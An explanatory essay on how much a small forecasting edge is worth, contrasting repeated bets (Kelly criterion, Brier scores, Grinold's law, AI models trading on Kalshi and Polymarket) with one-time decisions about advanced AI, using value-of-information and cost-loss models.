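# What a small forecasting edge is worth: repeated bets and one-time decisions about advanced AI

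## What is a forecasting edge, and what makes a decision one-shot?

A probability forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or an even chance that AI will be able to do all of a company's programming by 2028. People pay for forecasts because they hope to act on them. How much a slightly better forecast is worth depends a good deal on how often the buyer gets to act, as two imaginary people illustrate.

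A bettor who wins 53% of her bets at even odds, gaining or losing a dollar for each dollar staked, has a small forecasting edge. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) uses a player like her as a standard example. Because she loses 47% of her bets, she is hard to tell from someone guessing. After 100 one-dollar bets she still has about one chance in four of being behind. After 1,000 bets that chance is about 3%, and after 10,000 it is roughly one in a billion. Professional traders rely on the same effect. *Trading with an Edge* (Bethke and Tricker, 2019), a research note from the investment firm Graham Capital Management, reports that many well-known trading strategies predict market moves little better than a coin toss, and that a small edge is enough.

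The other person runs an AI laboratory and must decide whether to publish a new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Published weights can't be recalled, because anyone can copy them. Suppose the laboratory's advisers forecast as well as the bettor, and on the question that matters most they have good reason to say 53% when everyone else says 50%. The laboratory makes this decision only once, so their skill can't show over repeated rounds. The value of those three points is much less clear for the laboratory, or for a charitable funder facing a similar choice, than for the bettor.

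### Edge, calibration and scores

An edge, written *d*, is the gap between a forecaster's better-founded probability and the one that the market, or the decision-maker, would otherwise use. Even odds amount to a market probability of 50%, so the bettor's edge is three percentage points. Gamblers often mean something different by the word. Textbooks such as *Against the Odds* measure a bettor's edge as her expected gain per dollar staked. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, and for one of her bets it comes to

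0.53 × $1 + 0.47 × (−$1) = $0.06.

So the same player has an edge of three points in one sense and of six cents in the dollar in the other.

We need a record of past forecasts to tell whether a probability is "better founded". One test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is hard to achieve. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

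Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, with three wet days, the forecaster scored about 0.1, where a flat 30% every day would have scored 0.21. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so the figures in the original paper are twice as large.)

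A small edge barely changes a Brier score. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who correctly says 53% can expect 0.2491. The difference is less than a thousandth of a point, yet all of the bettor's income comes from that edge. Conversely, the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful ones, as meteorologists of Brier's day already objected.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander roughly estimated how much AI forecasters far better than today's best humans could improve on a good market. If the market gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, such a system would on average give it between 54% and 62%. The range is a guess based on analogy with past advances in forecasting and in chess, but it suggests that an edge of a few points is realistic.

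### Utility, and choices that come once

Expected value in dollars ignores how much the dollars matter to the person. Someone who stakes their entire savings of $100,000 on the 53% bet has an expected gain of $6,000, but most people would refuse, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. Utility is how much a result is worth to the person who gets it. Logarithmic utility, which counts each doubling of wealth the same, is one way to represent the reluctance to risk everything. It also underlies the Kelly rule for what fraction of one's capital to bet.

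A one-shot decision is a choice that someone makes only once, with no later rounds over which luck can average out. An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo without too much harm or expense. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. A patient who agrees to an amputation makes a choice that is both. The surgeon performs irreversible operations every week, so for the surgeon luck averages out. A town that votes once on closing its main street to cars makes a one-shot choice, but it can reopen the street later.

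### Forecasts of advanced AI

AI timelines are probability distributions over the date when AI with a stated ability arrives. The ability has to be specified because AI that can write a laboratory's software may come well before AI that can run its research. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses several such milestones and revises its dates every few months. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

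The group's forecasts changed little in August but a lot in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Revisions of this size are far larger than the two- or three-point edge a better forecaster might offer, and a funder who had planned around the April dates had reason to plan again by the end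 of the year.

A single date also leaves out most of a probability distribution. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

AI risk forecasts give probabilities for harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help, or human extinction. Some are conditional, such as estimates of how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, collects both kinds from subject experts and from generalists with strong track records.

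Its chief executive listed the decisions that this work informs in a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), an essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold. The list includes AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards required as models become more dangerous, and so affect when a company trains or releases one. It also includes grantmaking and the career choices of people who want to work on AI safety before it is too late to matter. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, for example, asked for proposals for better AI benchmarks partly because forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. That example is publicly documented, but outsiders mostly have to take the institute's word on the scaling policies because it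 cannot publish the details.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the same essay, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI predictions said the survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and whose predictions hold up. It is not meant to produce numbers for important decisions.

### The claim that a small edge is worth little

*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the starting point for the case against paying for slightly better forecasts. A strong poker professional's advantage over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs it over fewer than roughly a hundred thousand hands. Poker players can play more hands, but with the arrival of powerful AI, the essay says, "we get one hand". It recommends spreading money over many different bets, including new methods of long-range forecasting, so it does not dismiss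 forecasts as useless.

People who work with institutions add that a few points of probability rarely change what anyone does. A grant investigator at the charity Founders Pledge, replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, knew of no consequential institution outside finance that would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. The director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, who used to work at the UK Treasury, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) that officials do not care about a 2% gain in accuracy, but benefit from learning that two people in the same room disagree by 40 points. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US goes further in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), arguing that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth working on if every small change in timelines can upset it. These are the impressions of experienced people, some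 of whom have an interest in the answer, and none of them offers a measurement.

In its strongest form, the claim is that a small forecasting edge gains its value through repetition, but the most serious decisions about advanced AI will be made once and not reversed. The people making them will nearly always do the same thing whether the forecast is 53% or 50%. If a decision turns out badly, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was a poor forecast or bad luck. On this view, funders and laboratories should pay next to nothing for forecasts that are only slightly better.

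However, the stakes may be so large that even one percentage point matters. If a step could do a trillion dollars of damage, an error of one point in its probability misjudges the expected loss by $10 billion, a hundred times the sum that *Forecasting is Way Overrated* says effective altruist funders have spent on forecasting. But correcting that error is useful only if it leads someone to act differently. A laboratory that would go ahead at either 5% or 6% gains nothing from knowing which is right.

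So it matters how close the decision is to its threshold, written *t*, the probability at which the best action changes. *Timelines to what?* gives an example very close to the threshold. Someone can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more useful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, and only work before that date counts, the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years worth 1.4 each, which is also seven. If it arrives a year earlier, the job is better by 6 to 5.6, and if it arrives a year later, the degree is better by 8.4 to 8. A one-year change in the forecast can therefore change the best choice, but the gain is less than half a year's work. Other assumptions can change the choice too. When the essay replaces the single date with a distribution, the degree comes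 out slightly ahead, but it falls behind when the essay also gives extra weight to work done before 2029. The author says those weights may be "totally wrong".

The "one hand" may also be a series of decisions. The same essay argues that the decisions shaping AI's effects have "a distribution, not a deadline", and cites rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Funders make grants every year and laboratories release several models a year, which puts them somewhat closer to the bettor's position. But her bets are independent, so her errors tend to cancel, while a funder who expects advanced AI too soon repeats the same mistake in every grant and the errors add up.

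### Two separate questions

The poker argument tends to mix two questions, whether an edge is useful and whether expected value is the right guide for a choice made once. The bettor can justify using expected value from her own results, since her average gain over 10,000 bets will be close to six cents. Someone who decides once has no such record, so they need a different argument for weighting outcomes by their probabilities, or a different rule. But whichever rule they use, a better forecast may or may not be useful.

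Suppose a laboratory is considering a step that brings a benefit of 10 units if it goes well and a loss of 100 if it goes wrong. The usual estimate of the risk is 3%, and a better forecaster puts it at 1%. The step's expected value is 6.7 units at 3% and 8.9 at 1%, and it stays positive until the risk passes about 9%. A laboratory that follows expected value therefore goes ahead either way, and the better forecast doesn't change its decision. A second laboratory thinks averages are a poor guide to a gamble nobody can repeat, and refuses any such step with a risk above 2%. It would refuse this step at 3% and go ahead at 1%, so its decision depends on which forecast it uses.

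## How does a small edge grow over many bets?

To maximise her expected wealth, the bettor who wins 53% of her even-money bets should stake everything every time, because each dollar staked gains six cents on average. If she starts with $100 and does this ten times, her expected wealth is $179. But she has only about a 1 in 570 chance of winning all ten bets and ending with $102,400, and otherwise she goes broke. Thorp concludes that betting to maximise expected gain is usually a bad idea. Staking the smallest sum allowed is also unattractive, because it minimises the gain along with the risk of ruin.

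### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956) proposed the best-known compromise in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. The gambler stakes the same fraction of her capital on each bet, and chooses the fraction that makes her capital grow fastest in the long run.

Call the fraction *f*, the chance of winning *p* and the chance of losing *q*. At even odds, a win multiplies her capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, starting from X₀, she has

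X₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Over many bets the share of wins settles near *p* and the share of losses near *q*, so the average growth per bet approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f),

where log is the natural logarithm. To find the best fraction, set the slope of this curve to zero:

p / (1 + f) − q / (1 − f) = 0, which gives f = p − q.

The slope is positive at f = 0 and falls steadily from there, so this point is the maximum. The bettor who wins 53% of the time should therefore stake 0.53 − 0.47 = 6% of her current capital on each bet. Thorp calculates that the logarithm of her capital then grows by about 0.0018 per bet, and that doubling her capital takes about 385 bets.

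Her average gain per bet is 0.36% of her capital (six cents on each dollar of a 6% stake), twice the rate at which her capital typically grows. The difference arises because a win followed by a loss leaves her with less than she started with. For example, $100 becomes $106 and then $99.64. After 385 bets, she still has more than one chance in four of being below her starting point.

It is useful to write this in terms of her edge *d* of three points. The best stake is 2d. For small stakes, log(1 + f) is close to f − f²/2 and log(1 − f) is close to −f − f²/2, so

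g(f) ≈ 2df − f²/2,

and at f = 2d the growth is about 2d². With d = 0.03 this gives the same 0.0018. Halving the edge to 1.5 points quarters the growth, and doubling the money takes about 1,540 bets instead of 385. The reason is that a bettor with half the edge earns half as much on each dollar and should also stake half as many dollars.

A small edge can make money over enough bets. Thorp calculates that someone who wins 51% of the time and stakes 2% of her money on each bet has a 92% chance of doubling her money at some point within 10,000 bets.

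At other odds the formulas change a little. On a prediction market, a contract that costs *m* dollars pays $1 if the event happens, so the price serves as the market's probability. The best fraction to spend on it is (p − m) / (1 − m), and growth is roughly d² / 2m(1 − m). A three-point edge produces faster growth when the price is far from 50 cents. A bettor who correctly estimates 13% when the price is 10 cents grows her money about two and a half times as fast as one who correctly estimates 53% when the price is 50 cents.

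### Growth and information

Kelly used gambling to study what a communication line is worth if it sometimes makes mistakes. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while he can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, he stakes everything and doubles his money on every game, but if it is right only 53% of the time, he is in the same position as Thorp's bettor.

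Information theory measures the value of such a tip in bits. A perfectly reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. A tip that is right 53% of the time carries about 0.0026 bits, so about 385 of these tips add up to one bit. That is also the number of bets needed to double the money, because each bit allows one doubling.

Kelly proved this in general. If the odds are fair, the gambler's fastest possible growth, in doublings per bet, equals the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. Mutual information is how much the tip reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. Odds are fair when the payout matches the true chances, so a $1 bet on a team with a 25% chance of winning returns $4 if the team wins. Without the wire, nobody's capital can grow at fair odds, so all the growth comes from the information.

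If the odds are wrong but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can make money even without a wire. The wire then adds exactly its mutual information to the growth rate he could achieve without it. Once the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas get more complicated and this equality no longer holds.

Barron and Cover showed that, in markets in general, side information can raise an investor's growth rate by at most the mutual information, a result Erkip and Cover (1998) restate in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*. The gain reaches this limit in a horse race, because a gambler can bet on every possible outcome separately, but it may fall short in a stock market. Suppose an investor can't borrow and can hold either cash, which earns nothing, or a share that will rise by 5% or 10% with equal probability. A perfect tip about which rise is coming carries one bit, but it adds nothing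 to her growth because she would put all her money in the share either way.

### Many bets with a little skill

In 1989, the finance researcher Richard Grinold published a rule of thumb for investment managers, known as Grinold's law. Under this rule, performance is roughly skill times the square root of the number of independent bets, where performance is the average gain divided by its typical swing and skill is the correlation between forecasts and results.

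A skill of 0.05 is about the same as winning 52.5% of even-money bets. On a single bet it gives a performance of 0.05, and the investor has about a 52% chance of coming out ahead. Over 400 bets, performance is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the chance rises to about 84%. She would need a skill of 1, or perfect foresight, to do as well with one bet.

The bettor who wins 53% of the time has a skill of 0.06. Over 1,000 equal bets, her performance is 0.06 × √1,000, or about 1.9, so her chance of being behind after 1,000 bets is about 3%, compared with 47% after one bet.

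The bets have to be independent, though, and even a weak correlation between them removes much of the benefit of making many. If each pair of the 400 bets has a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to only about 19 independent bets, and the investor's chance of coming out ahead falls from 84% to about 59%. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to two. The funder whose grants all depend on the same AI timeline is in roughly that position.

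### What the growth depends on

Besides many independent bets, the bettor needs stakes that she can scale up and down, feedback, and a correct estimate of her edge.

Kelly stressed that his rule requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and vary the stakes. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should ignore the logarithm and choose the bet with the highest expected gain, because his winnings add up rather than compound. With a 53% chance of winning each time, 385 weeks of betting would earn him about $23. Many important decisions allow even less freedom to adjust the stakes. A laboratory can't stake 6% of its capital on publishing a model's weights and increase the stake next time if things go well.

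A bettor learns from feedback whether she has an edge. Over 1,100 bets, her win rate will typically differ from its true value by about 1.5 points, so a three-point edge stands out only modestly from luck. An edge half as large needs four times as many bets to stand out as clearly.

Misjudging the size of the edge is costly because the best stake depends on it. If the bettor stakes more than 6% of her capital, it grows more slowly, and past about 12% it shrinks. At 15% she still gains 0.9% of her capital per bet on average, but over a long series her money halves about every 300 bets. Thorp shows that if she keeps staking more than about 12%, her capital will almost surely fall towards zero eventually.

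Suppose she wins 53% of the time but believes she wins 56%. She then stakes 12% and makes no money in the long run, even though she is right that the market's 50% is too low. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. A Kelly bettor's growth equals the distance between the market's probabilities and the true ones, minus the distance between her own probabilities and the true ones. Here the market is three points too low and she is three points too high, so the two distances cancel out.

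The formula also implies that growth is about twice the bettor's advantage over the market in expected Brier score when the odds are close to even, so her improvement of 0.0009 is enough to double her money in 385 bets.

Betting too little is safer than betting too much. A bettor who stakes half the Kelly fraction keeps about three-quarters of the growth, and her swings are half as large. If she has overestimated her edge by a factor of two, her half stake is the correct Kelly stake. Many professionals bet a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason.

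*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly* (Ziemba, 2016) uses a simulation to show how much protection this gives. A gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, at odds ranging from even money to 5 to 1. Every bet has an expected gain of 14 cents per dollar staked, so the gambler is expected to win 57% of even-money bets and 19% of 5-to-1 bets, where 16.7% would break even. Ziemba and Donald Hausch ran the series 1,000 times with each staking rule.

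| Result, starting from 1,000 | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Average final wealth | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest final wealth | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

In the unluckiest of the full-Kelly runs, the gambler lost more than 98% of his money, even though he made 700 favourable bets and knew his edge correctly. Half Kelly reduced the share of runs that ended without a profit from 13% to under 5%, but it also cut the median result by more than half. In a later set of 2,000 runs on the same bets, the gambler using quarter Kelly made a profit in 98% of runs and never lost more than about half of his money, but he ended with only about 4,300 on average.

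The average full-Kelly result is nearly three times the median because a few very lucky runs pull it up. The ergodicity critique of expected value starts from this difference between the average result and the typical gambler's. Ziemba, answering the economist Paul Samuelson, accepted his objection that the Kelly rule is best only for people with logarithmic utility.

### Do accurate AI forecasters make money?

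AI systems can now produce thousands of forecasts, which makes them a good test of whether small edges turn into money. Their accuracy has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But a system can match superforecasters without having an edge over a market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater's AI lab, describes a system that equalled superforecasters on the same benchmark but was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the system had some information that the prices lacked.

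Turning such information into profit has proved hard. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. The models searched the web, made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and could put no more than 15% of their account in any one market. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. One, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%. The same models did better on the exchange Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets on offer. They lost an average of 1.1% over four weeks, although one of the six made no trades.

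Grady and colleagues built a test around the Kelly rule in which AI models bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football, using real odds from 2023–24. The models had years of match and player data, could write their own prediction software, and received new results after each matchday. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only three of 25 attempts ended in profit. The researchers found that the models adapted poorly and made little allowance for errors in their estimates.

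Trading costs are part of the trouble, especially for small edges. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a tool for testing trading programs on past market data, gives Kalshi's fee for an order that executes immediately as 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The 53% bettor expects to gain three cents on that contract, so the fee takes more than half of her edge. Growth depends on the square of the edge, so it falls to about a sixth, and doubling her money takes about 2,200 bets rather than 385. If she posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it, she pays only a quarter of the fee, but she may not get the trade. Bookmakers are worse, since the odds in the football test included a margin of about 5.3%, which would leave a 53% bettor with almost no edge.

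Much also depends on how a system turns its forecasts into stakes. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, applied several staking rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on Kalshi and Polymarket questions. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. In the rule they recommend, the number of contracts bought is proportional to the gap between the forecast and the price. If trading costs nothing, the expected profit from this rule has two parts:

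profit = (forecaster's accuracy advantage over the market) + (gap between forecast and price)².

The accuracy advantage is the difference in expected Brier scores, so a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still make money. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster is right that the contract is underpriced and earns a profit on average by buying it. Under the Kelly rule, however, it would stake 80% of its capital on each such bet and soon be ruined.

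The simulated trades used real prices and assumed that the trader's own orders didn't move them. The best three models were slightly more accurate than the market. With the recommended rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 39% on the money staked, Claude Fable 5 earned 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 27%. More than half of each return came from the second part of the formula. Kelly staking lost the entire budget with four of the five forecasters that the researchers compared in detail, and made a huge but unreliable gain with the fifth. Gu and colleagues attribute Kelly staking's poor results to its sensitivity to badly calibrated probabilities. Most of the 18 models lost money overall.

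In a real-money test of the approach over 26 days in April and May 2026, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi, after paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The pilot shows that a program can carry out the strategy despite fees and thin markets, but 236 orders in less than a month are too few to estimate its edge well.

A much smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 59 of their own program's past trading decisions on Polymarket with different staking rules, keeping the forecasts the same. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Making stakes proportional to the apparent edge, which is nearly the rule that Gu and colleagues favour, lost 55.5%. Only the full system made a profit, earning 15.9%. It dropped doubtful trades,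 limited its exposure to any one event and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount.

The difference is most likely due to the quality of the forecasts. The replay's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always saying 50%. Betting more when the apparent edge is larger magnifies a forecaster's errors as well as its skill, and this forecaster was often wrong when it disagreed most with the market. The 15.9% profit came from 42 trades, so it could easily be luck.

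Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings. Before fees, the 53% bettor would need about 6,000 bets to do this, or 200 a week, and AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. So the story is arithmetically possible without extraordinary foresight, provided there are enough independent bets and the bets don't move the prices. But founders with a product to sell have more reason to talk about their programs' wins than about losing everything.

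Trading profits also don't have to come from better forecasts. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the AIs making money on Polymarket mostly do it by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, exploiting price differences between related contracts, or reacting to news faster than anyone else. His own company has made hundreds of trades based on forecasts, but the results have varied wildly, and he thinks there are too few trades to judge.

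Even a real edge stops compounding once the stakes become large relative to the market. Astral Codex Ten's author asked the founder with the $2 million whether he could do the same again over the next seven months and reach $200 billion. He said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people's AIs were beginning to compete for the rest.

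## When does a slightly better forecast change a single decision?

A better forecast helps with a single yes-or-no decision only if it changes the decision. Its value therefore depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new choice would be.

### The value of information

Decision theorists combine these two things in the value of information, which is how much better someone expects to do if they see a piece of evidence before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea for business decisions in a 1961 book, and the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard published a short general account in 1966.

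A follow-up paper, *Value of Information Lotteries* (Howard, 1967), works through the case of a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost anything up to $1 million, and the lowest competing bid could be anything up to $2 million, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

Now suppose the company could learn one of the two unknowns exactly before bidding. If it learned its own costs, it would adjust its bid a little, and its expected profit would rise by only about $10,000. If it learned the lowest competing bid, it could bid just below that, or stay out if the price was too low, and its expected profit would double, rising by $281,000. Those increases are the most the company should pay for each piece of information.

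These are averages, and the result in a single case can be quite different. Howard calculated that if the company learned its own costs, its profit would be unchanged in 19 of 32 cases and lower in seven. For example, the company might learn that its costs are low and cut its bid, when it would have won at the higher price anyway. Even information that is worth buying will often look useless or harmful afterwards.

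### Why free information doesn't hurt on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof. Someone who looks at the evidence first can pick the best action for each possible result, instead of picking one action to cover them all. She could still pick the same action every time, so she can't expect to do worse by looking.

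In symbols, let f(j, k) be the probability of seeing result *k*, multiplied by the expected utility of action *j* once she has seen it. Deciding without the evidence gives her the largest total that any single action can reach:

max over j of [ f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … ].

Deciding with the evidence gives her the sum of the largest terms:

[ max over j of f(j, 1) ] + [ max over j of f(j, 2) ] + …

Each term in the second expression is at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second total can't be smaller. The totals are equal only if one action is best whatever the result. So free evidence has value to her if some possible result would change her choice.

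Several people had found versions of this argument before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved it in a note he never published. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a similar argument using repeated bets in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag, where red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. A bettor who sees the colour before each toss can bet differently on each kind. In one version, Hosiasson assumed that the frequencies of events would exactly match their probabilities, so a better-informed bettor would actually end up with at least as much as a less-informed one.

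Good's proof doesn't require repeated choices or that assumption. Its probabilities are one person's degrees of belief, so information can have value in a one-time decision, at least for someone who accepts expected utility as a guide to such decisions.

The result also requires that the evidence be free and that the person interpret it correctly. If she takes an overconfident forecaster at his word, she may do worse than if she had ignored him, just as a Kelly bettor loses money by overestimating her edge. Finally, the result assumes that nobody else reacts to her having the evidence. A man who has a mechanic inspect his car before he sells it may get lower offers, because buyers will wonder what he found out.

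### One choice and its threshold

Suppose a mayor can spend $30,000 on temporary barriers that would prevent $100,000 of damage if the river floods this spring. Call the cost of acting *C*, the loss *L* and the probability of a flood *p*. If she does nothing, her expected loss is *pL*, so the barriers are worth buying if *pL* is more than *C*, or *p* is more than *C/L*. Her decision threshold *t* is therefore *C/L*, or 30%. Meteorologists call this the cost–loss model and have used versions of it since the early twentieth century.

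The mayor thinks the chance of a flood is 20%. Her expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the barriers cost, so she doesn't buy them. A hydrologist then offers to take some measurements that will move her probability up or down by *d*, with equal chance. (The two moves have to balance. If she expected the measurements to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now.)

If d is five points, her forecast will end up at 15% or 25%. She won't buy the barriers in either case, so the measurements are worth nothing to her. If d is 15 points, her forecast will end up at 5% or 35%. At 35% her expected loss without barriers is $35,000, so she buys them and is $5,000 better off on average. This happens half the time, so the measurements are worth $2,500.

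The general rule is that the forecast is worth nothing if d is no larger than the gap between p and t. Otherwise it is worth

½L(d − |p − t|).

The expression in brackets is how far the forecast can move her probability past the threshold. Each percentage point past the threshold is worth 1% of L, and she halves the result because the forecast moves her probability in the right direction only half the time. The same formula applies if she starts above the threshold, where a reassuring forecast would save her the cost of the barriers.

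| Probability of a flood before the forecast | Value if it moves by 3 points | Value if it moves by 5 points | Value if it moves by 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 28% | $500 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| 30% | $1,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

A five-point forecast is worth as much to a mayor who starts at the threshold as a 15-point forecast is to one who starts ten points away. A perfect forecast would be worth $14,000 to the mayor who starts at 20%, because she would buy barriers only when a flood was coming, cutting her average cost from $20,000 to $6,000.

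As in Howard's example, a forecast that is worth having may not look that way afterwards. If the mayor who starts at 20% gets the 15-point forecast, there is a 50% chance that it makes no difference, a 32.5% chance that it leads her to spend $30,000 on barriers and no flood comes, and a 17.5% chance that the barriers save the town a net $70,000. The forecast does harm almost twice as often as it helps, but on average the savings outweigh the losses, so the result of one spring is not enough to judge the hydrologist fairly.

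The threshold may be less certain than the forecast. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, extends the cost–loss model to precautions that only partly work. The threshold is then the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the mayor's barriers would stop only half the damage, her threshold rises from 30% to 60%, and even the 15-point forecast becomes worthless. An engineer's estimate of how well the barriers work might help her more than a better flood forecast.

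Richardson also allows for attitudes to risk by replacing money with utility. Someone especially worried about a large loss will act at a lower probability. If the mayor would buy the barriers at 22% because she fears that a flood would bankrupt the town, a five-point forecast can change her decision after all. The AI laboratory that refuses any risk above 2% is in the same position.

### What happens over many choices

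Suppose instead that there are 100 houses along the river, and a flood would do $1,000 of damage to each, so the total at stake is still $100,000. Protecting the first house costs $10, the second $20, and so on up to $1,000 for the last, so their thresholds run from 1% to 100%. At a 20% chance of a flood, the mayor protects the first 20 houses.

The five-point forecast is now worth $125 on average, though it was worth nothing when she had a single large choice to make. If the chance rises to 25%, she protects five more houses, with expected gains of $40, $30, $20, $10 and $0, or $100 in total. If it falls to 15%, she leaves five of the original 20 unprotected and gains $150.

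More generally, if thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average value of the forecast is

½Ld².

This follows from the formula for one choice. The graph of a forecast's value against the threshold t is a triangle with a height of ½Ld at t = p and a base from p − d to p + d, so its area is ½Ld². Halving the edge d halves both the share of decisions the forecast can affect and the average gain on those decisions, so the value falls to a quarter, as Kelly growth does.

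With a three-point edge, the forecast can affect only about six decisions in every 100. If each decision has $100,000 at stake, those six gain $750 each on average, so the average gain across all 100 is $45. Someone who makes thousands of such decisions can count on gaining about $45 per decision. A person making only one will probably gain nothing, but if her probability is right at her threshold, the forecast is worth $1,500 to her, or 33 times the average.

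If she has a rough idea of p and t, though, she can work out before she pays whether the forecast could affect her choice. Repeating the decision spreads the forecast's value more evenly without creating any of it.

This also shows that the bettor has an advantage over the mayor besides the number of her bets. On a prediction market, the threshold for buying a contract is its price, which is also her best estimate of the probability before she does any research. She therefore always starts at the threshold, where a small edge is worth the most. Fees reduce this advantage. If it costs 1.75 cents to trade a 50-cent contract, evidence that moves her estimate by less than 1.75 points is worthless to her, even if she could make the same trade a thousand times.

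### The Brier score as an average over decisions

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier score is closely related to the average value of forecasts in the cost–loss model. The calculation starts with many people who each have one dollar at stake and act on the same forecast *f*, but whose thresholds are evenly spread.

- If the event happens, the people whose thresholds are above f have not protected themselves. They lose a dollar when they could have paid *t*, so each is 1 − t worse off than with perfect foresight. Averaged over everyone, this comes to ½(1 − f)².
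- If it doesn't happen, the people whose thresholds are below f have spent t for nothing. Averaged over everyone, this comes to ½f².

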